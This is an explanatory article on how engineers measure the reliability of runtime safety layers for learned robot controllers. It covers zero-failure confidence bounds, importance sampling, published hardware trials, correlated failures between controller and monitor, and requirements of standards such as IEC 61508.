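The share of hazards missed is 1 minus the coverage. Even with a small false-alarm rate, most interventions can be needless. Suppose 100 of a million steps are hazardous, and the layer has 99% coverage and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. It intervenes correctly 99 times and needlessly about 1,000 times.

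A single coverage figure can also hide a weak spot. *EvoPlan* (2026) sorts collisions between simulated robots and people by cause. For both controllers tested, the shield cut collisions with people in front of the robot by at least 82%. For collisions with people crossing from the side or behind, the reduction was 76% with one controller but only 35% with the other.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) groups the results under three headings. *Safety gain* is the hazard that the layer removes, *residual hazard* is what remains, and *availability cost* is the performance lost. Part of that loss may occur because the controller isn't adapted to the layer. In *SAGE* (2026), a barrier-function filter reduced collision steps from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand but lowered a robot group's task success from 67.3% to 59.3%. With the same filter and controllers trained by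 a different method, success reached 71.0%, with 0.5 collision steps per thousand.

### What trials without a failure show

If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
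|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A safety layer that fails in 0.6% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 500 runs without a failure. Completing 500 runs without a failure therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.6% on the layer's failure rate. This bound is not an estimate of the true rate, since a perfect layer would produce the same record. One failure in 500 runs would raise the bound to about 0.95%.

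The same calculation applies to hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a failure. A hundred vehicles running day and night would take almost three and a half years. If one failure occurred during the test, the total would rise to about 4.7 million hours. Showing that a system meets the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure.

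The bound is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the vehicle 50 times in each of ten warehouse layouts gives 500 runs, but if the layout determines whether the layer fails, they provide little more evidence than ten trials. Test hours from before a software update count only if engineers can show that the update didn't make the system less safe.

### Searching for failures

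Most ordinary trials contain no hazard, so engineers can learn more from each run by searching for conditions that lead to a crash. A search program might vary when a worker steps out, how fast the worker moves and how much grip the floor has. After each simulated run, it records the smallest distance between the vehicle and the worker, then changes the settings to reduce that distance. Within a few hundred runs, it can find a crash that random testing might not find in a million.

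Each crash gives the engineers something to fix. But if 200 of 1,000 searched runs end in a crash, the 20% mainly reflects how well the program searches, so it isn't a failure rate. A search that finds no crashes doesn't justify the 3/n bound either, because the program may have searched only the wrong region.

*Importance sampling* makes it possible to calculate a rate. The engineers make dangerous conditions more common in the tests by a known amount, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If condition x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the tests, the estimated failure rate over n runs is

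(1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that fail.

Suppose a worker steps out in 1 of every 10,000 aisle trips, and the layer fails in 2% of those cases. The true failure rate is 2 per million trips, so random testing would take about five million trips to produce ten failures. If the engineers instead make the worker step out in half of the simulated trips, 1,000 trips contain about 500 such events and ten failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

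10 × 0.0002/1,000 = 2 per million.

Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 1%, which is 5,000 times too high.

The result depends on the assumed real frequency. If workers actually step out once in 1,000 trips, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The tests must also include every condition that can cause a failure. If they never include falling racks, the estimate leaves out the failures that falling racks cause, however dangerous the racks are.

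A single failure can change the estimate greatly if it occurs in conditions that the engineers made less common. For example, a failure in a trip where nobody stepped out would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate from 2 per million to about 2 per thousand. Engineers should therefore check how much of the estimate comes from a few heavily weighted failures.

A search and importance sampling work well together. The search finds the dangerous conditions, and engineers then choose fixed test probabilities that make those conditions common. They calculate the rate only from a fresh set of runs, because the runs in the search depend on earlier results.

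### Trials on real robots

Published hardware trials are far too small to demonstrate very low failure rates, but some compare the same controller with the safety layer on and off.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes a robot arm that sorted blocks while a person reached for others, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The safety layer can stop the arm along its planned path if continuing might cause a forbidden collision or too strong an impact.

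Yoo and colleagues tested a wheeled robot with three learned controllers in three places, while people who did not appear in the training data walked around it. Their safety layer is a neural network trained to imitate a barrier-function filter that had the exact positions of obstacles in simulation. On the real robot, the network receives only camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed action.

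Corsi, Kim and Fox's robot navigated indoors by following a written instruction. Its shield used laser distance readings.

| Trial | Runs with each setting | Unsafe runs, layer off | Unsafe runs, layer on | Tasks completed, off | Tasks completed, on | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* | 120 | 120 | 0 | 95 | 96 | not reported |
| Yoo and colleagues | 90 | 51 | 19 | 37 | 62 | not reported |
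| Corsi and colleagues | 18 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 11 | active in 7.8% of steps |

The totals for the robot arm combine four sets of 30 runs. Without the layer, every run broke a safety limit, and the arm was outside its limits 56% of the time. Moving too fast near a hand counted as a violation even if nobody was hurt. With the layer, no run broke a limit, as the next column shows. This is strong evidence that the layer enforced these limits in the tasks tested. For any one task and controller, though, 30 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

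The same trial shows that task success depends on how the safety layer intervenes. In the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 80% of runs when the layer slowed it along its path, but in only 43% with a barrier-function filter. The filter often pushed the arm sideways into positions outside the training data, from which the controller had trouble recovering.

In Yoo and colleagues' trial, the layer reduced the share of runs with a collision from 57% to 21%. Collisions with people fell from 29 to 10, and collisions with fixed obstacles fell from 22 to 9, but runs that timed out rose from two to nine. Collisions were less common in simulation, where the layer reduced the share from 47% to 14%. Ninety runs per setting are too few to measure the difference between the trial and simulation precisely.

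Corsi and colleagues' trial is the smallest of the three. If the shield made no difference, a split as uneven as five collisions to none would occur by chance just under 5% of the time. Eighteen runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%. The intervention figure may also include steps in which the shield checked the action and left it unchanged, because the paper's formal definition counts a shield as active whenever the controller's input lies outside the region verified in advance.

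The real robot completed its task less often than the robot in the simulated indoor tests. Corsi and colleagues suggest that errors in its position estimate may partly explain the difference. The shield did not need that estimate, so it could still prevent collisions when the controller had trouble finding its goal.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* reports ten trials per method on a delivery robot. The robot completed all ten with each of two learned safety filters, and seven with the best planner that had no filter. The result is less relevant to learned controllers because the safety filter was the learned part.

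*FAITH* (2026) shows a humanoid robot recovering from a push while avoiding boxes, but it gives no safety statistics and doesn't measure the effects of sensor noise or delay. Such a demonstration proves that the software can run on the robot, but it doesn't show how often the software would prevent harm.

### Why engineers can't just multiply the failure rates

If the controller and the safety layer are tested separately, their failure rates can be multiplied to estimate the crash rate only if the two failures are independent. In that case, if the controller creates a hazard on 1 trip in 1,000 and the layer misses 1 hazard in 1,000, the vehicle should crash once in a million trips.

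Suppose fog makes both components worse:

| | Share of trips | Controller creates a hazard | Layer would miss a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Fog | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Average over all trips | | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even if the failures are independent within each type of weather, the crash rate is

0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.09,

or about 45 per million trips. That is 45 times the result of multiplying the averages, and almost all of the crashes happen in fog.

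Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why the failures of two components can be linked. Some situations are harder than others for any design, so when one component fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one and the other component is more likely to fail too. Using separate teams and separate code doesn't remove this link.

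The correct formula is

P(crash) = P(controller creates a hazard) × P(layer misses it, given that the controller created it).

In the fog example, the second probability is about 4.5%, not 0.1%. Engineers therefore have to measure the layer's miss rate on hazards that the actual controller creates. Hazards placed at random will give the wrong figure if the controller fails more often in difficult conditions.

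#### When a better controller makes the vehicle less safe

Retraining the controller can change the layer's miss rate even if the layer stays the same. Suppose a controller creates 100 hazards per million trips and the layer catches 90, leaving 10 crashes. After more training, the controller creates only 20 hazards, but 15 of them are of a kind that the layer can't catch. Crashes rise from 10 to 15 per million trips, even though the controller by itself is five times safer.

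Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect by testing controllers from different stages of training with the same layer. They found that improving the controller could make the layer less effective, and that the vehicle could even become less safe as the controller became safer. Their simulated vehicle was simple, so the study shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. Engineers should therefore test the controller and the layer together again after every retraining.

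#### A case where multiplication works

Littlewood and Rushby show that one kind of multiplication is valid. It uses the probability that the simple component contains any relevant fault at all, instead of its failure rate. If the component is perfect, the system doesn't fail. If it is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time the complex component does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most

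P(complex component fails) × P(simple component is imperfect).

If the complex component fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one's design contains a fault, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Hard situations don't invalidate this calculation, because whether a design contains a fault doesn't change from one situation to the next.

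Their motivating example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, which makes such a claim more believable. A proof of a warehouse vehicle's safety layer could support a similar argument, but "perfect" must cover the sensors, the braking figure and the rules as well as the code. Engineers also have to quantify their confidence in all of these, and a shared mistaken belief can make them overconfident about both components.

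A safety layer sometimes reuses information from the learned system, for example to avoid needless braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that this can preserve the original safety guarantee if the information comes from a function independent of the one whose failures the layer guards against. For example, a layer that guards against missed obstacles can't use the detector that may miss them to decide that the road is clear.

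### What safety standards ask of the layer

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 fewer than one per ten million. To demonstrate these rates with 95% confidence from trials alone, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure for level 2 and 30 million for level 3, so they also need evidence from design and analysis.

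*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains how the standard's 2010 edition applies to a learned component with a separate monitor. The two must have "sufficient independence". Engineers must analyse what could disable both and how a failure in one could spread to the other, then remove the underlying causes. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, but the monitor must meet the full integrity level originally assigned to that component. The paper applies the same principle to the integrity levels used for road vehicles.

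This approach avoids the multiplication problem because the monitor has to meet the whole requirement by itself, however reliable the controller is.

Littlewood and Rushby note that the designs recommended for commercial aircraft include some in which a simple component monitors a complex one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency also applies operating domains to individual learned components, with limits on place, time of day and environment. For a runway detector, these limits determine which weather and lighting conditions the tests need to cover.

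Dario and colleagues point out that staying inside the domain isn't enough. A test set therefore needs examples of conditions outside the domain, unfamiliar conditions inside it, and familiar cases that the network gets wrong.

Developers bring this evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists doubts that the argument should address, such as whether the monitor and the sensors are independent enough and whether a monitor that intervenes too often makes the wider system less safe. The monitor can also become outdated as sensors wear out or the surroundings change, so the safety layer may need retesting even if it initially passed every test.
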